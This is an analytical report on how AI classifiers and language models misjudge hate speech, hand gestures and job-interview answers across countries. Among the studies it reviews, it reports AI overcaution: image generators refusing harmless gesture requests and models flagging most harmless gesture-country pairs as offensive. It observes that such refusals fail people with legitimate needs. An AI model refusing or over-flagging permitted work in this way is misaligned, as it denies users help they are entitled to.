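| It does | "bastard": rightly recognized | "hindus": a false sign of toxicity |
| It does not | "madarchod": a missed insult | "indian": rightly ignored |

These examples come from the researchers' outline of the method, and one of them turned out to be wrong. In the actual clusters, "indian" was with "muslim" and "hindu" among the words that raised the score, so it belongs in the top right cell.

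### The raters in Nigeria

The researchers then recruited 25 people to judge the words in each country except Jamaica, where they could not find raters. Each person rated 60 words, 10 of them controls, as inoffensive, sometimes offensive, highly offensive or unknown. This gave five ratings for each of 250 words per country.

The researchers expected local people to find the group of words containing "muslim" and "feminist" no more offensive than the words that didn't change the score. They expected the weakly recognized words, such as "presstitute", to be more offensive. The results matched both predictions in India and largely matched them in the other countries.

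In Nigeria, though, raters found the group containing "feminist" and "africans" more offensive than the words that did not change the score, and slightly more offensive than the weakly recognized ones. Ghosh and colleagues took this as evidence that people inside a community interpret words differently from outsiders. They may be right, but the same group also contained "maggot" and "junkie", which are insults in most places. The published averages cover whole groups, so they cannot show whether Nigerian raters objected to identity words such as "feminist" or only to the insults grouped with them.

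Even if raters did object to "feminist", it is unclear how a classifier should treat the word. Giving tweets that contain it higher toxicity scores would match local opinion, but it would also penalize Nigerians who call themselves feminists. The raters also judged words in isolation, and an inoffensive word can be part of a hateful sentence.

### Why deleting the words did not help

The team also tried to remove the unwanted associations. Perspective's own training data was not available, so they trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on comments Jigsaw had released for a public competition. They chose 120 suspect words and tried three remedies: deleting every training comment that contained one, replacing the words with a blank token, and training further on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments for each word.

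One measure was the chance that a toxic comment without the word would score higher than a harmless comment with it. It began at 0.88, fell to 0.86 after deletion or replacement, and rose only to 0.90 after balancing. Deletion also reduced the model's F1, which combines precision and recall, from 0.70 to 0.60. The model remained biased against words it had never seen in the toxicity data. The researchers concluded that the bias probably came from pretraining, when DistilBERT learned from general text.

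### Perspective since 2021

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without labeling the versions, so the scores in the 2021 study may not match later ones. Hartmann and colleagues describe a case in which other researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Perspective's handling of "Tamilian" may or may not have improved in the same way. Jigsaw also never documented who had labeled the training comments, so outsiders could measure such errors but not trace their cause.

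The service's last day will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which cites advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. Hartmann and colleagues have archived the service's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text.

Perspective's influence will last longer, because developers also used it to build language models. Of the 223 papers that Hartmann and colleagues classified by use, 29 used Perspective to filter training text and 61 used it to evaluate language models. If the filter removed harmless text about a group, a model had less of that text to learn from, and a test based on the same scores could not reveal the loss. This argument is plausible, but Hartmann and colleagues did not measure the size of the effect, and their examples are mostly of African-American English and LGBTQ speech rather than speech from the seven countries.

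### The same classifier in four countries

The 2021 study tested words. Measuring how often a classifier is right about whole posts requires a random sample with local labels. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sampled 20,000 tweets from one day in September 2022 for each of eight languages and four countries where English dominates on Twitter. Three trained annotators labeled every tweet. The scores below are average precision, in percent, which summarizes precision over all levels of recall. A random ranking would score about the same as the share of hateful tweets, which was under 2% everywhere.

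| | United States | India | Nigeria | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 12.3 | 42.9 | 8.6 | 9.1 |
| Best open-source classifier | 9.8 | 7.8 | 30.9 | none found |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 4.9 | 13.4 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Aya 23 (8 billion parameters) | 4.7 | 10.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Perspective, an American tool, did much better on Indian tweets than on American ones. This is partly because hate was more common in the Indian sample (1.7% of tweets against 0.5%), which by itself raises precision. Comparing classifiers within one country avoids this problem. In Nigeria, a classifier built for Nigerian tweets scored more than three times as high as Perspective, though its advantage may be somewhat inflated because the annotators' guidelines drew on the definition used to train it. The Kenyan figures are the least certain, since that sample contained only 31 hateful tweets.

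More data does not seem to be enough. According to *From Languages to Geographies* (2024), English accounted for all the hate-speech datasets in the same eight languages in 2016 but only 39% in 2023. Yet the 2024 study of the 12 samples found no significant link between the amount of labeled data for a language or country and performance there. Performance was instead correlated with how closely the groups covered by research datasets matched the groups that people attacked locally (0.76 across the samples). A classifier trained mainly on hate against one group has few relevant examples to draw on where people attack another. Religious hatred, for example, made up 41% of the hate in the Indian sample and was absent from the Kenyan one.

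### Transfer between 14 languages

Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, tested how well a model trained to detect hate speech in one language detects it in another. They took public datasets in 14 languages and trained a separate copy of Llama 3 on each, with about 9,000 examples per language where that many were available. They tested every copy on all 14 languages, which gave 196 combinations. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts, on a scale of 0 to 100.

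Models trained and tested on the same language scored 90 or more in six languages, including English, Arabic and Turkish. Results across languages varied widely:

| Trained on | Tested on | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Urdu | Hindi | 85 |
| Indonesian | Persian | 79 |
| English | French | 78 |
| English | German | 69 |
| Bengali | German | 42 |
| Chinese | Arabic | 38 |

Transfer worked well within five overlapping clusters of languages: Persian, Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian; Urdu, Hindi and Bengali; Indonesian and Malay; Korean and Chinese; and French, Spanish, English and German. Of the factors measured, similarity of linguistic structure best predicted transfer (correlation 0.46), followed by overlap in the years when the data was collected (0.35). A difference in dataset size had a weak negative effect (−0.19). Linguistic similarity does not explain why Indonesian helps with Persian, which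 belongs to a different language family. Bokaei and colleagues suggest shared religious and political themes as a hypothesis, based on reading examples.

Combining all 14 training sets helped some languages and hurt others. Compared with training on a single language, Spanish gained 5 points, while Persian and Malay each lost 16. When the researchers combined only the languages within a cluster, no language lost and some gained up to 6 points. We would expect this pattern if the same features were evidence of toxicity in some places and evidence against it in others, as in the earlier example of pooling regions A, B and C. However, the evidence is weaker than it looks because the team had chosen the clusters from the same results.

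The misclassified posts are more informative about changes in meaning. Models detected open abuse even in languages distant from the one they were trained on. A model trained on Persian detected a French death wish that contained a racial insult, and one trained on Spanish detected crude Chinese abuse of feminists. But the Spanish model missed a Chinese post saying that the Yang family had ruined an emperor's reputation, a historical allusion used to belittle women. The model trained on Korean did better on such posts. A model trained on Urdu missed Bengali sarcasm that the Bengali model detected.

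None of these scores predicts performance on a live platform, because about half the posts in most of the test sets were hateful. Suppose a classifier has 90% recall and 90% specificity. On a balanced test its precision is 90%. If only 0.29% of posts are hateful, its precision is under 3%:

(0.0029 × 0.9) / (0.0029 × 0.9 + 0.9971 × 0.1) ≈ 0.026

The 0.29% is a measured rate from *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), which enlarged the Twitter sample to 540,000 tweets.

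### Models that take the reader's background into account

People in different countries disagree about what is hateful even when the language is English. For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) had people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label the same 1,580 posts, with five people per country for each post. The majority label was the same in all five countries for only 56.2% of posts.

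That figure overstates the importance of nationality. Any two countries agreed on 78.8% of posts on average, while two groups of five people drawn at random from all the countries agreed on about 81%. Most of the disagreement would therefore exist without any national differences. Some pairs of countries agreed less often, such as Singapore and South Africa, which agreed on only 74%.

*Seeing Hate Differently* (Cai and Zafarani, 2025) used this dataset to build a model that predicts whether a particular person would call a post hateful. The dataset records eight facts about each rater, such as country, religion and sex. Seven of these alone allow about 91 million combinations, but there were only 1,064 raters. The model therefore learns from every subset of a rater's attributes, so a judgment by an American Christian man also counts as evidence about Americans, Christian men, and so on. It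 turns each subset into a list of numbers, adds these lists together using learned weights to represent the person, and combines the result with a representation of the post.

The researchers' model predicted 77.4% of judgments correctly. The best ordinary language model they trained on the same data, with the rater's background added to the text, reached 76.4%. GPT-5, which had only a prompt and no training on these raters, reached 71.1%. When the researchers removed the part of their model that represents the rater, its accuracy fell to 76.2%, so that part added only 1.2 percentage points.

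Cai and Zafarani doubt that their model has captured culture at all. They gave it the phrase "These disgusting" followed by either "female" or "male", expecting each sex to be more sensitive to an attack on itself. The model predicted higher hate scores from women in both cases. Women may have been stricter raters, or the model may have learned something other than culture. In a separate test of a language model, adding a rater's nationality, religion and sex slightly lowered accuracy, from 57.2% to 56.8%, while adding the rater's earlier judgments raised it to 61.5%.

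### Larger language models

Large language models that have learned from text in many languages should make fewer errors like the one over "madarchod", and the successful transfer of open-abuse detection supports this. Deciding which standard applies to an ambiguous post is harder. GPT-4 matched American verdicts on 80.6% of the posts in the five-country dataset and Singaporean verdicts on 74.7%. The gap remained on posts where all five raters from a country agreed (95% against 87%), so noisy labels do not explain it. Asking GPT-4 whether a post was hateful "in Singapore" slightly lowered its agreement with Singaporeans, to 73.3%.

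GPT-5.1, a newer model, found most of the hateful tweets in the 2026 Twitter study, but only by also flagging many harmless ones. The older classifiers had the same trade-off. They often misclassified swearing as hatred and quotations of hateful words as endorsements. Performance was worst in non-European languages. OpenAI has since released stronger models, but none of these studies has retested "Tamilian" in the 33 sentences with a current one.

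Language models also disagree with each other. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026) compared eight open models on comments from Singapore in English, Chinese and Malay. The best was 95% accurate on a sample that people had checked, but agreement between models was only about 0.42 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The study therefore does not treat any model's estimate of the total amount of hate as reliable. The three language communities differed most in whom they attacked and less in how and why, which fits the earlier finding about local targets.

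Newer moderation models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let an operator write the definition of harm into the prompt. This improves on Perspective, which applied one definition to everybody, because an operator in Lagos can now state a local rule. But the result then depends on what the operator knows. *Mod-Guide* (2026) tries to supply some of that knowledge by having a language model consult texts contributed by Indigenous and religious minority communities before it comments on a post.

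Older classifiers are still useful for choosing which tweets human moderators review first. In the 2026 Twitter study, the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores included about half of all hateful tweets. In a simulation, about 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent most exposure to hate in German, but Arabic needed at least ten times as many, partly because there were more tweets and partly because the classifiers ranked them less well.

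## Hand gestures that are friendly in one country and offensive in another

Gestures, like words, change meaning across borders. Richard Nixon offended people in South America by making the OK sign with both hands, and George H. W. Bush offended Australians by making a V sign with his palm facing inward. Both signs are *emblematic gestures*, which convey one message without speech. The same gesture can mean something else in another community, which is a semantic change in the terms used earlier.

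*Mind the Gesture* (Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI systems recognize these differences. Its dataset, MC-SIGNS, covers 288 of the possible pairings of 25 gestures with 85 countries.

### Who decided what was offensive

The researchers took 181 of the pairs from travel advice, workplace etiquette guides and anthropological studies. They added the remaining gestures for the United States and Canada. Because guidebooks rarely list gestures that are safe, they also asked two language models to list countries where gestures that offend Americans might be acceptable.

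About five people then rated each pair as hateful, offensive, rude or not offensive. The raters came from the same United Nations subregion as the country but not necessarily from the country itself, so the labels are only approximately local. A Filipino, for example, could have judged a gesture for Vietnam. The instructions also encouraged raters to find offense by asking them to consider whether the gesture might offend anyone in any part of the country, including grandparents, women and minorities, and whether it had ever been offensive in the past.

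A gesture-country pair counts as offensive if at least three raters chose any of the three negative labels, or if even one chose "hateful". The OK sign counts as offensive in the United States because one rater called it hateful, since white supremacists have used it as a code, although the other four saw nothing offensive. The quenelle, a French gesture resembling a Nazi salute, also counts as offensive there, although four of five raters considered it harmless. The written sources had listed 7 of the 25 gestures as offensive in the United States, but 12 count as offensive under this rule.

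One vote out of five is a low threshold. If each rater independently had a 10% chance of choosing "hateful", 41% of pairs would qualify through that label alone (1 − 0.9⁵). The researchers chose this rule because a gesture aimed at a minority may be recognizable mainly to that minority. Deciding how many votes should be enough is a general problem in testing with local people.

The rule favors systems that flag a lot, because flagging the American OK sign counts as a success even though most raters would disagree. It also leaves a set of clearly harmless pairs, with no "hateful" votes and usually no more than two negative ones, so flagging many of those is hard to justify. The main patterns remained when the researchers instead required all five raters to choose a negative label.

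### When the prompt names the gesture

In the most direct test, the prompt named both the gesture and the country. The researchers asked two image generators, OpenAI's DALLE-3 and Google's Imagen 3, for images such as a person crossing their fingers in Vietnam, and counted refusals. Language models chose one of the four labels for a gesture described in words. Models that accept images, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, did the same for a gesture shown in a photograph.

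| | Recall | Specificity | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALLE-3 | 10.7% | 93% or more | 1.5 or more |
| Imagen 3 | 47.7% | 70% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o, from photographs | 87% | 42% | 1.5 |
| Gemma 2B, from text | 99% | 1% | 1.0 |

For the image generators, a refusal counts as a flag. The likelihood ratio follows from the other two columns.

GPT-4o and Imagen 3 were about equally good at telling offensive gestures from harmless ones, as measured by their likelihood ratios, though GPT-4o had much higher recall. It caught more offensive gestures mainly because it flagged more gestures of every kind, including 58% of the harmless ones. Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, missed almost no offensive gestures because it called nearly everything offensive, so its answers contained no information about where each gesture is offensive.

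A system that flags a share p of all gestures at random has a recall of p and a specificity of 1 − p, so it can reach any recall without any knowledge of individual countries. GPT-4o cleared 42% of harmless pairs, whereas random flagging with the same recall would have cleared only 13%. But some of that advantage may come from knowing that certain gestures, such as the middle finger, are rude almost everywhere, rather than from local knowledge.

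Adding a description of the scene did not help the models tell offensive gestures from inoffensive ones. Among the image-reading models that already flagged heavily, including GPT-4o, recall rose from 70–87% to 80–94%, but specificity fell from 30–42% to 15–33%.

Naming a country in the prompt may in itself have made Imagen 3 more likely to block a gesture. It blocked 4 of the 25 gestures (16%) when the prompt named no country, compared with 30% of the harmless gesture-country pairs when it did. The comparison is rough because the mix of gestures was different.

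Refusal is also a crude response for an image generator. Someone writing a guide to Vietnamese etiquette might need a picture of the gesture, and a short warning would help them more than a refusal.

### The same gesture in the United States and elsewhere

To find out whether a system uses the country at all, researchers need to show it the same gesture in at least two countries with different answers. Yerukola's team did this with the United States as the fixed point. They matched 11 gestures that counted as offensive there with one country where the gesture was acceptable and another where it was offensive. For the OK sign, these were Argentina and Kuwait. They matched the 13 gestures that were harmless in the United States with countries where they gave the most offense, for example the thumbs-up with Iran and the V sign with Ireland. (They left out the middle finger because they had no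 country where it was acceptable.)

Both image generators handled gestures that are offensive in the United States better than gestures that are offensive elsewhere. DALLE-3 correctly refused 27–41% of gestures when they were offensive in an American context, but only 8–16% when they were offensive in another country. Imagen 3 was right 66–67% of the time about gestures offensive only in the United States, and 25–33% of the time about gestures offensive only elsewhere.

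Yerukola and colleagues conclude that every kind of model they tested leans toward the United States, but the results for GPT-4o are harder to fit into that conclusion. On the 13 gestures that are harmless to Americans, it was right in 86.7% of cases abroad and only 30% of cases in the United States. Because it called 70% of these gestures offensive even in the United States, where they aren't, its high score abroad is weaker evidence that it knows what they mean in Iran, Ireland and Vietnam.

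There are so few gestures that each one changes a score by 8 or 9 percentage points, so small differences between scores mean little. The American list also includes the OK sign and the quenelle, each because of a single vote.

### Crossed fingers in Vietnam

Americans cross their fingers to wish for good luck. In parts of Vietnam, the gesture can be deeply offensive, especially to women. Suppose a travel company asks an image generator for a person using their hand to wish someone luck in Vietnam. The prompt doesn't specify a gesture, so the generator has to select one.

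It may well draw crossed fingers. A plausible explanation is that in the training data "good luck" appears with crossed fingers far more often than with any Vietnamese gesture, while "Vietnam" appears mostly with faces, clothes and streets. The generator can then match every word of the prompt by drawing crossed fingers on a street in Hanoi. In symbols, what it has learned is roughly

P(crossed fingers | luck, Vietnam) ≈ P(crossed fingers | luck)

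The country named in the prompt changed the picture but not the gesture. A model can use the region only if its training taught it how the answer depends on the region. GPT-4 had a similar problem when researchers asked it about hate speech "in Singapore".

The researchers tried this with ten gestures that are friendly or neutral in the United States, always for countries where they offend. Across all ten gestures, DALLE-3 drew the American gesture 84.1% of the time and Imagen 3 60.5% of the time. When GPT-4o was given a photograph of a gesture and asked a question such as whether one could use it to wish someone luck in Vietnam, it wrongly approved in 82.8% of cases.

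That last figure is startling next to the 86.7%. GPT-4o flagged most of the gestures that offend abroad when asked how offensive they were, but approved most of them when asked whether a traveler could use them. The two sets of gestures and countries overlap but aren't identical, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a model with reliable information about the Vietnamese meaning would be expected to answer consistently. More likely, the request for an offensiveness rating pushed GPT-4o toward labeling gestures offensive, and the friendly wording of the other question pushed it toward approval.

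A low error rate on the friendly question also doesn't prove knowledge, because the American gesture was wrong in every case in this test. A model that always answered "no" would have made no errors. Among the language models, which had to suggest a gesture in words, Gemma 2B had the lowest error rate (19.0%), even though it couldn't tell offensive pairs from harmless ones.

Adding context that would alarm a local person did not make the image generators refuse more often. One prompt placed a man with crossed fingers at a women's community gathering in Vietnam, where the gesture would be especially offensive. DALLE-3 refused 4.5% of the offensive requests that included scenes like this, compared with 10.7% of those that didn't.

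### Tests of newer models

All of these systems are old by now. The closest thing to a successor is *NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026), also led by Yerukola, which covers gestures along with gifts, table manners, rituals and other visible behavior. It contains 3,272 pairs of images from 16 countries, and the images in each pair differ in one detail that matters locally. In a Japanese example, a guest gives a plate decorated with either four koi, which is offensive because the word for "four" sounds like the word for "death", or three, which has no particular meaning. Three people from the country checked each pair.

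The model receives one image at a time, with the country named, and classifies the behavior as culturally meaningful, offensive or neutral. It gets credit only if it classifies both images in a pair correctly. A model that gives the same answer twice always fails, which removes the reward for over-flagging. Random guessing would succeed on about 11% of pairs. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of 21 models, succeeded on 25.3%, and GPT-5.2 on 22.7%.

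The separate scores for offensive images show why the pairs are needed. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 17.9 on offensive images and 60.0 on neutral ones. Since 18.2% of the images were offensive, a program that called every image offensive would score about 31 on the offensive ones. GPT-5.2 scored lower than that, although it was much better at judging pairs. Gemini 3 Flash scored 53.8, well above that baseline.

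GPT-5.2's low score also implies that it now errs in the opposite direction, missing at least 82% of the offensive images unless its flags were less accurate than random ones. But this may have more to do with the test than with the model. GPT-4o, which flagged 87% of offensive pairs in MC-SIGNS, scored only 20.5 on this test, and by the same reasoning it missed at least three-quarters of the offensive images. The MC-SIGNS prompt offered three negative labels out of four and included instructions to consider every possible sensitivity, while the newer prompt offered one negative label out of three. The images and customs also differed, but how readily a model flags a gesture as offensive seems to depend heavily on the prompt's wording.

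The American advantage did not appear in this test. Fifteen of the 21 models did worse on the United States than on their own average, the same number as for Vietnam, while Brazil and Argentina were among the easier countries. This result is weak because there were only 92 American pairs, but it is a reason not to assume that models always do best on American customs.

Part of the difficulty is seeing the detail. GPT-5.2 got 22.7% of pairs right when shown the images and 45.3% when given written descriptions instead. The descriptions stated the relevant behavior outright, so the remaining errors suggest that it often didn't know the local rule or didn't apply it.

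*SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, 2026) also found a gap between recognizing a gesture and interpreting it. The study showed models six common gestures in settings such as a construction site, a hospital ward and a living room. GPT-4o named the gesture correctly 98.4% of the time but chose the right response only 53.3% of the time. Always choosing the most common response for each setting, without looking at the image, would have scored 58.3%. LLaVA-NeXT, an older open model, caught 99.4% of the cases that called for an emergency stop, but only by ordering stops so often that just 16.7% of them were right. The study compared workplaces and homes rather than countries, but here too the models could look more competent than they were.

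Newer models are still worse than people at guessing what a hand movement means from its shape. In *The Visual Iconicity Challenge* (2025), hearing people who knew no sign language correctly guessed 40 of 96 signs. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 28 and GPT-5.4 got 14.

Many visual signs other than hand gestures also have local meanings. In *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), participants in Nigeria flagged a generated picture of a cat's eye as harmful because people there associate cats with witchcraft. A filter for violence or nudity isn't designed to catch such a picture.

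*CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,709 descriptions of scenes that look ordinary but are harmful in one of six world regions. Some include an insulting gesture, others a political code or a religious offense. A language model rated each scene from 0 to 10, once with no cultural background and once in the role of an anthropologist from the region. Its ratings were 0.82 points lower on average without the role.

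Giving a model a regional role could simply make it stricter, which would be over-flagging again. To check, the researchers included 2,648 descriptions whose harm is obvious anywhere, and the ratings for these were about the same with and without the role. With each regional role, the model also mainly recognized the hidden harms of that region. Naming the culture therefore brought out some local knowledge, unlike in the crossed-fingers test.

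But the effect shrank when the researchers told the model to look for cultural meanings, and also when they warned it against inflating its scores. Because every scene in the benchmark is harmful somewhere, the results don't show how often the "anthropologist" would condemn a harmless scene from its own region. A convincing test would have to include both friendly and offensive gestures for each country. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models than the ones in *NormViz*, and these may do better.

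## Job interviews from India and Britain scored by language models

Styles of self-presentation vary between countries, as gestures do. Many companies now ask applicants to record video answers to interview questions, with no interviewer present, and use software to score the recordings. The software treats the way somebody answers as a sign of competence, so its scores carry a judgment about how people should present themselves.

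*Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores that two language models gave to interview transcripts from Indian and British job seekers. The Indian job seekers scored lower even after the researchers removed names and places from the transcripts. The two groups also differed in age and experience, so the cause of the gap is less certain than the gap itself.

### The gap in scores

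The researchers recruited 100 Indian students from one university and 100 people in Britain and Ireland. Each person recorded answers to five questions. The first asked them to introduce themselves, and the other four were chosen at random from a pool on subjects such as leadership, skills and career goals. The interviews were for a generic professional role with no job title.

OpenAI's speech recognition program, Whisper, transcribed the recordings, and the researchers replaced identifying details with placeholders such as "Person X". Technical problems reduced the sample to 99 Indian and 95 British transcripts.

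The researchers then told GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to act as recruiters and not to speculate about the applicant's identity. For each transcript, the models rated statements such as "The interviewee looked competent" from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the ratings into four scores. Hireability and positive impression are overall judgments. Self-promotion measures how much applicants advertise their talents and accomplishments, and storytelling measures whether they told a clear and concise story.

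Median scores ranged from 2 to 2.75 for the Indian transcripts and from 2.75 to 3.25 for the British ones. The study's rank tests also give the probability that a randomly chosen British transcript scored higher than a randomly chosen Indian one, counting ties as half. This probability would be 50% if the two groups had scored alike.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hireability | 76% | 80% |
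| Positive impression | 77% | 80% |
| Self-promotion | 61% | 53% |
| Storytelling | 79% | 75% |

Modesty doesn't explain the low Indian scores well. The gap was smallest for self-promotion, and for Gemini it was no larger than chance could produce. The models mostly rated the Indian applicants as having promoted themselves, but still gave them lower scores for hireability.

### Long sentences, long words and stories

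To look for the cause, Rao and colleagues fitted a regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes when the others are held fixed. The factors were the applicant's region and five measures of language: variety of vocabulary, average sentence length, reading ease, frequency of hedging words (such as "maybe"), and frequency of assertive words (such as "clearly").

With these measures held fixed, British transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability, 0.49 on positive impression, 0.28 on self-promotion and 0.83 on storytelling. Hedging and assertive words had no significant effect. Longer sentences and easier text were both associated with lower scores. Rao and colleagues concluded that the models give higher scores to concise, dense language, which could penalize the long, formal sentences common in Indian academic English.

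The regression gives little support to the point about long sentences. The study measured reading ease with the Flesch formula:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Sentence length therefore enters the regression twice, directly and through reading ease. Ten more words per sentence directly lower the predicted hireability score by 0.14, but they also lower reading ease by about 10 points, which raises the predicted score by 0.16. The two effects nearly cancel for the other three scores as well. Longer words still predict higher scores, with an extra 0.1 syllables per word adding about 0.14 points to hireability.

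Sentence length is a doubtful measure here because speech has no punctuation, and Whisper added the sentence breaks when it transcribed the answers. The vocabulary measure divides the number of different words by the total number of words, so it tends to fall as an answer gets longer. Answers with more varied vocabulary tended to get lower scores for self-promotion and storytelling, but this could simply be because the models gave longer answers higher scores.

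The 0.44 points therefore combine the effects of everything that differed between the groups apart from the five measures, so they are not the effect of being Indian. One possible cause is narrative form, since storytelling had the largest unexplained gap. Interview researchers look for stories that describe a situation, the task, what the applicant did and the result. Someone asked about a conflict at work might instead explain how people should handle conflicts. That person may be just as good at handling them, but a model that associates such stories with good candidates would give a lower score.

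### Why removing names leaves the proxy in place

Rao's team also tested whether names affected the scores. They made eight versions of each of 50 Indian transcripts, with names that suggested a man or a woman, northern or southern India, and an upper or lower caste. GPT-4o's scores did not vary significantly with caste or region. The gender of the name had a small effect on two of the four scores, but this effect disappeared in a follow-up test.

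The result for caste is encouraging, but every name in the test was Indian, so it did not measure whether a British name would have raised the scores. The transcripts used to compare the two countries had no names, so names cannot explain the gap between India and Britain.

A model can still disadvantage Indian applicants in two ways without seeing their names. It may infer from the wording that the speaker is Indian and expect less of them, or it may reward a style more common among British applicants without inferring anyone's nationality. Telling the model not to speculate about identity addresses only the first, and Rao's results are not enough to tell which one occurred.

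Models can infer ethnicity from indirect cues in a résumé. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) created 100 résumés without names for real job advertisements in Singapore. They added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that are stereotypical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women, and left everything else unchanged. Gemini 3 Flash identified the intended ethnicity almost perfectly from the languages alone, with an F1 score of at least 0.97. Its score fell to 0.13 without any of the additions.

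The additions also affected the models' choices. When 18 models compared each version with the original résumé, the Chinese men's versions had an average rank of 1.3 among the eight groups, while the Indian applicants' versions came last at about 6.6. These ranks exaggerate the differences, since the win rates of the best and worst groups differed by only 6 or 7 percentage points in the average model. Asking for a short explanation before the verdict did not reliably narrow the gap, and on average widened it slightly.

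Some of this preference could be reasonable, since membership in a robotics club may indicate an applicant's technical interests. To rule this out, the researchers tested résumés that differed only in the languages listed, and the Chinese version won most often in all four models. None of the advertisements required a particular language, but about three-quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so an employer there could have a reason to want Mandarin speakers in a job that involves customers. Mandarin would usually be less useful to an employer in Nairobi. Because the study covered only Singapore, it doesn't show whether the models would adjust for that difference.

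### Other differences between the two groups

Rao and colleagues compared groups that differed in much more than nationality:

| | Indian group | British group |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 18 to 23 | Half were 30 or older |
| Students | All | 64 of 100 |
| Women | 42 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| English | Fluent, by their own account | First language |
| Recruited through | One university | Prolific, a website for research volunteers |

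Age may be the most important of these. A 35-year-old asked about leadership can describe a team at work, but a 20-year-old may have only a college project to describe. Differences in experience could explain the large gap in storytelling, as could differences in culture, and the regression did not adjust for age. Comparing the Indian students only with British students of the same age would be a useful first check.

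The Indian and British interviewees also differ in first language, so any penalty might apply to everyone who speaks English as a second language, including Germans and Brazilians, and have nothing to do with Indian conventions.

Rao and colleagues acknowledge the age difference and the possibility that the British answers were better. They still find the gap concerning because they say both groups were randomly selected job seekers. This argument is weak because neither group was a random sample of its country's job seekers.

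Transcription may have added to the gap. The team manually reviewed 30% of the transcripts and found that most errors involved names of people and places, which they then replaced. Smaller errors may have remained, especially in the Indian transcripts. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, one hiring-software company said its transcription got fewer than 10% of words wrong for English speakers in the United States, but 12% to 22% for non-native speakers with accents from other countries.

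Errors in transcription and errors in scoring have the same result for a rejected applicant, but they need different remedies. If the gap disappeared once people had corrected the transcripts by hand, the employer would need better speech recognition rather than a change in how the model scores answers.

The two models are also old. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that racial bias in résumé screening reversed direction between generations of language models, so a current model might treat Indian applicants differently than these two did.

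### Asking local recruiters

A style of answer means something different in India than in Britain only if it indicates a different level of competence in each country. Rao's study could not show such a difference because its only measure of competence was the models' own scores.

Indian and British recruiters could rate all the transcripts, after someone had corrected them and matched the applicants by age. If both groups of recruiters preferred the British answers by about the same margin as the models, the Indian applicants probably did answer less well. If only the British recruiters preferred them, the local standard would differ, which is a normative change as defined earlier.

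Schmid Mast, Frauendorfer and Popovic (2011), in *Self-Promoting and Modest Job Applicants in Different Cultures*, carried out half of this design. They showed 44 Swiss and 40 Canadian recruiters a video of either a self-promoting or a modest applicant. All the recruiters were native French speakers, so language could not explain a difference between the two groups. The Canadians were more inclined than the Swiss to hire the self-promoting applicant, and they preferred that applicant to the modest one. Self-promotion helped because recruiters took it as a sign of competence.

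This experiment varied the judges and kept the applicants the same, the reverse of what Rao's team did. The experiment shows that a single presentation can receive different verdicts in two countries, but not which verdict was right, since nobody observed either applicant at work.

Local recruiters may also share the bias that their ratings are supposed to reveal. In *To hire or not to hire*, evaluators heard applicants for tutoring jobs speak with either a standard American or a Turkish accent. They considered the American-accented speakers more competent, even as mathematics tutors, although the evaluators were not native speakers and the Turkish accent marked an applicant as part of their own group. If Indian recruiters also associated British English with ability, their ratings would match the models' scores, and an employer might wrongly conclude that the scores were fair.

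### Comparing scores with job performance

Later job performance would be better evidence. The scores have changed their meaning if people with the same score s go on to perform differently in the two countries:

E[performance | score = s, India] ≠ E[performance | score = s, Britain]

Such a difference can take at least two forms. One is a penalty that is the same for every Indian applicant. Suppose each loses half a point, so that Indians who score 2.5 work as well as Britons who score 3. A company that interviews only Indians can still rank them correctly, but a company that applies one cutoff to both countries will reject Indians who are as good as the Britons it accepts.

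Alternatively, the score may mainly separate Indians who have learned to tell stories in the expected form from those who haven't, and have little to do with how well they work. It would then rank Indian applicants badly even against each other, and lowering the cutoff would not fix this. In the earlier terms, the sign would have weakened. A comparison of group averages, such as Rao's, cannot distinguish the two cases. (Statisticians also have tests of whether a score measures the same quality in two groups.)

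Employers rarely have the necessary data because they only see how well the people they hire perform. If a company rejects everyone who scores below 3, it never finds out whether those people would have done well. It could instead have the software score applicants for a year, hide the scores from the people making hiring decisions, and later compare the scores with how the new employees performed.

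Whether a low score is fair would also depend on the job, even if the answers were the same. Telling a concise story in a British style may be part of the work for somebody who sells to British customers, but it's probably irrelevant for a programmer in Bangalore.

### Modesty and difficult questions

Other research confirms that people in different countries approach interviews differently, though most of it covers human behavior rather than automated scoring. Yeung's *Making an impression* describes a ten-country survey in which Americans scored "remarkably high" on all four kinds of self-presentation it measured. The survey asked people what they intended to do in an interview, which may differ from what they do.

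National differences in interview answers do not always match stereotypes. Zuo and Ren (2026), in *Strategic responses to negative self-assessment requests in job interviews*, compared how Chinese and French people would answer a question about their weaknesses. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they admitted a real weakness or presented a strength as one. But the Chinese respondents used more tactful language, while the French were more evasive and more likely to answer with satire or refuse outright.

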